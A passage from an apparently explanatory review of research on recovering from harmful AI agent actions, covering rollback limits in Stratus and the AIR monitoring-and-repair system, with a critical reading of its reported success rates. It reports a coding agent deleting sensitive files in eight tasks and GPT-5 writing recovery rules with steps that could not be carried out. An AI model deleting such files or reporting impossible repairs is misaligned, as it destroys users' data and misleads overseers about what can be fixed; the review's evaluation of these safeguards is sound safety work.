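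They also acknowledge that some changes are hard to undo completely, such as those that involve outside systems. An agent cannot take back an email or a payment. Undoing changes is also risky if someone else changes the system during an attempt. Stratus lets only one of its own agents make changes at a time, but if an engineer fixes something by hand, restoring the earlier state could remove the fix.

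### Responding after the harm

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) assume that some harmful actions will get through and give the agent instructions for dealing with them. AIR is a program that runs alongside the agent, with plain-language rules for what to check after the agent uses a particular tool and how to respond. Under one rule, the agent checks whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy and looks for others. The agent then writes a new rule, which AIR uses to block similar plans in future.

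The researchers report that AIR, using GPT-5, had success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing a repeat in three settings. These rates are weak evidence of how well it handles destructive commands. In the tests with a coding agent, repair was possible in only 7 of the 25 categories of harm, and deleting sensitive files was not among them. The agent deleted such files in eight tasks. AIR detected all eight deletions and prevented each from happening again, but it restored nothing. It runs its check after the agent acts, which is too late to save a deleted file unless something else has kept a copy.

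The evidence on preventing repeats is limited as well. Xiao and colleagues ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, and the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. Because the tasks did not change, this shows only that AIR can block mistakes it has already recorded. The researchers found no false alarms in simulated household tasks or web browsing, but they did not report this test for coding, where a rule that blocks deletions could also block a lot of legitimate work.

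Their most useful result for operators may be that written recovery steps help. When the agent had to work out its own recovery, its success rate fell from 92% to 81% in household tasks and from 98% to 77% in browser tasks. A company that lets an agent change production should therefore write the recovery procedure first and have a person check it. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some included steps such as "restore deleted file" when there was no copy to restore.
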